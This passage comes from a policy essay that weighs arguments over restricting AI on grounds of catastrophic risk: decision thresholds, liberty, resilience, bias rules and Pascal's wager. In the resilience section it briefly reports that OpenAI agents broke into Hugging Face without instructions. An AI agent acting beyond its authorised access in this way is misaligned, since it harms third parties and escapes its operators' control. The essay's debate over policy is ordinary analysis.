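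Casper and colleagues' conclusion fits the decision rule well, since a measure with little downside needs less evidence and information is valuable in itself. It also puts them closer to their opponents than their title suggests. They criticise a 2024 article in which 17 researchers, including Narayanan, said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They point out that five of the 17 had undisclosed industry affiliations. Those affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but its principle follows from the same decision rule, because mistakes in committal policies have serious consequences.

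### The case for restraint

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for decisions about AI catastrophe because they consider none of its inputs reliable. They argue that the probabilities have no sound basis because AI catastrophe has no useful reference class, that a policy's effect is uncertain in direction as well as size, and that people value the outcomes differently. They add that some restrictions violate the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they see no clear way to quantify that violation.

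A restriction could also make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, could do this because many products would then rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses. Suppose the halt in the third row of the table reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10% because researchers have more time, but also increases it by 8% because less careful developers catch up. The net reduction is only 2%, so the loss averted falls to $2 trillion and the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. If the halt increases the risk more than it reduces it, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it.

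The liberty argument is different because it would apply even if a halt were certain to reduce the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a government must be able to explain to the public why it is restricting people. They doubt a government could persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Less drastic policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, need not satisfy every reasonable person.

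It is hard to decide who counts as reasonable. Companies facing regulation have sometimes paid for research that casts doubt on a danger, as Casper and colleagues describe, and they benefit if the resulting disagreement is given weight. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that a powerful new system is safe, and developers who release it anyway expose others to a risk they never agreed to. The liberty argument is therefore weaker when a restriction protects people from someone else's choices than when it protects them from their own.

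#### Extraordinary intervention

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical case in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify preventing companies from selling some products. They argue that restrictions with certain features, such as a reliance on anticipated harm, need a stronger justification, and they call these restrictions "extraordinary." They do not oppose all precaution, and they consider US export controls on AI chips a modest measure.

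Their main example of the burden is nuclear nonproliferation, which has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has been at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Under the decision rule, strict controls on AI would impose a large burden and avert little loss, and both raise the threshold for acting.

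Two older cases show how restrictions based on anticipated harm can go wrong. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases are a fair warning, but people chose them to support an argument, as the AI Futures Project did with its four examples.

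Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals and terrorists. If those benefits alone cover the cost of a measure, the threshold for acting on AI risk is zero, and people who disagree about AI can still support the measure.

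Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control because, as the AI Futures Project points out, defensive AI systems would be of little help if they were misaligned too. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about burdening people who are not directly responsible for a harm also applies less well to loss of control. A developer may not be directly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but it is responsible when its own agents break into another company without instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. Because this kind of harm has now occurred, rules on how companies test and monitor their agents need less justification under the essay's criteria than they did in May 2026. A general halt to avoid extinction would still have to rely on anticipated harm.

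Little disagreement remains over measures that impose only a small burden. Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, and Casper and colleagues all support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on several measures that both sides want, including transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. Disagreement about extinction can't fully explain that inaction, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly blame on the government's general difficulty in making policy.

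### Whether rules against bias pass the same test

The AI Futures Project replied that if the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, the same standard applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's commitment to preventing entrenched discrimination. Rules against biased software restrict employers and developers, and some people reject the beliefs behind them.

Whether a rule is justified depends on what it requires. Suppose an audit finds that a hiring program marks down women's applications, as Amazon's did, and a regulator orders the employer to stop using it. That order is easy to justify because the harm is documented, the restriction falls on the company responsible, and hardly anyone thinks employers should be free to reject women for being women.

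A rule that sellers of hiring software must first prove it will not increase inequality is much harder to defend. It relies on anticipated harm and restricts developers for decisions that employers make. It also requires the state to choose a definition of fairness, and reasonable people disagree about whether a fair program should select equal shares of each group or apply the same criteria to everyone. The liberty principle counts against this rule as it does against licences for powerful models. Supporters of either would have to show that the harm was likely and that nothing less restrictive would work.

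The retort is therefore a good test, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly pass it. They do not propose a licence of this kind, and their 2025 essay even criticised laws that treat all uses of AI in fields such as hiring or insurance as high-risk, since a program that only reads scanned forms is fairly harmless. For the social harms on their list, they want governments to strengthen institutions such as the free press and to protect workers, which costs money but restricts few people.

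### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, however small, the decision rule seems to lead to absurd results. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. If that makes the loss a million times larger than in the halt example, the probability threshold falls from 4% to 4 in 100 million, and almost any frightening story would justify stopping AI research.

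The same reasoning can justify the opposite policy. A halt might delay a medicine that would have saved humanity from a future pandemic. Because the possible loss is almost unlimited either way, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can measure either.

Safety researchers can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities or on the value of future generations. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, multiplied by the about 8 billion people now alive, gives about 30 million expected deaths. Governments routinely spend money to prevent much smaller losses, so the comparison with Pascal's wager does not fit these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a 1% risk of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy if taken at face value.

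Critics object that nobody should take forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI at face value. Even if serious forecasters give estimates above 0.1%, that doesn't show that the risk is that high. One common scoring rule imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Past data can't settle the matter either. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a projection from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but it would describe current systems and not the future ones people worry about.

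What a government should do depends heavily on which probability estimate it uses. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that some measure would reduce the risk by a tenth. At a probability of 5%, the measure is worth up to $500 billion, which is more than the cost of the six-month halt. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is worth up to $38 billion, enough for a large programme of testing and research but not for the halt. At one in a million, it is worth $10 million.
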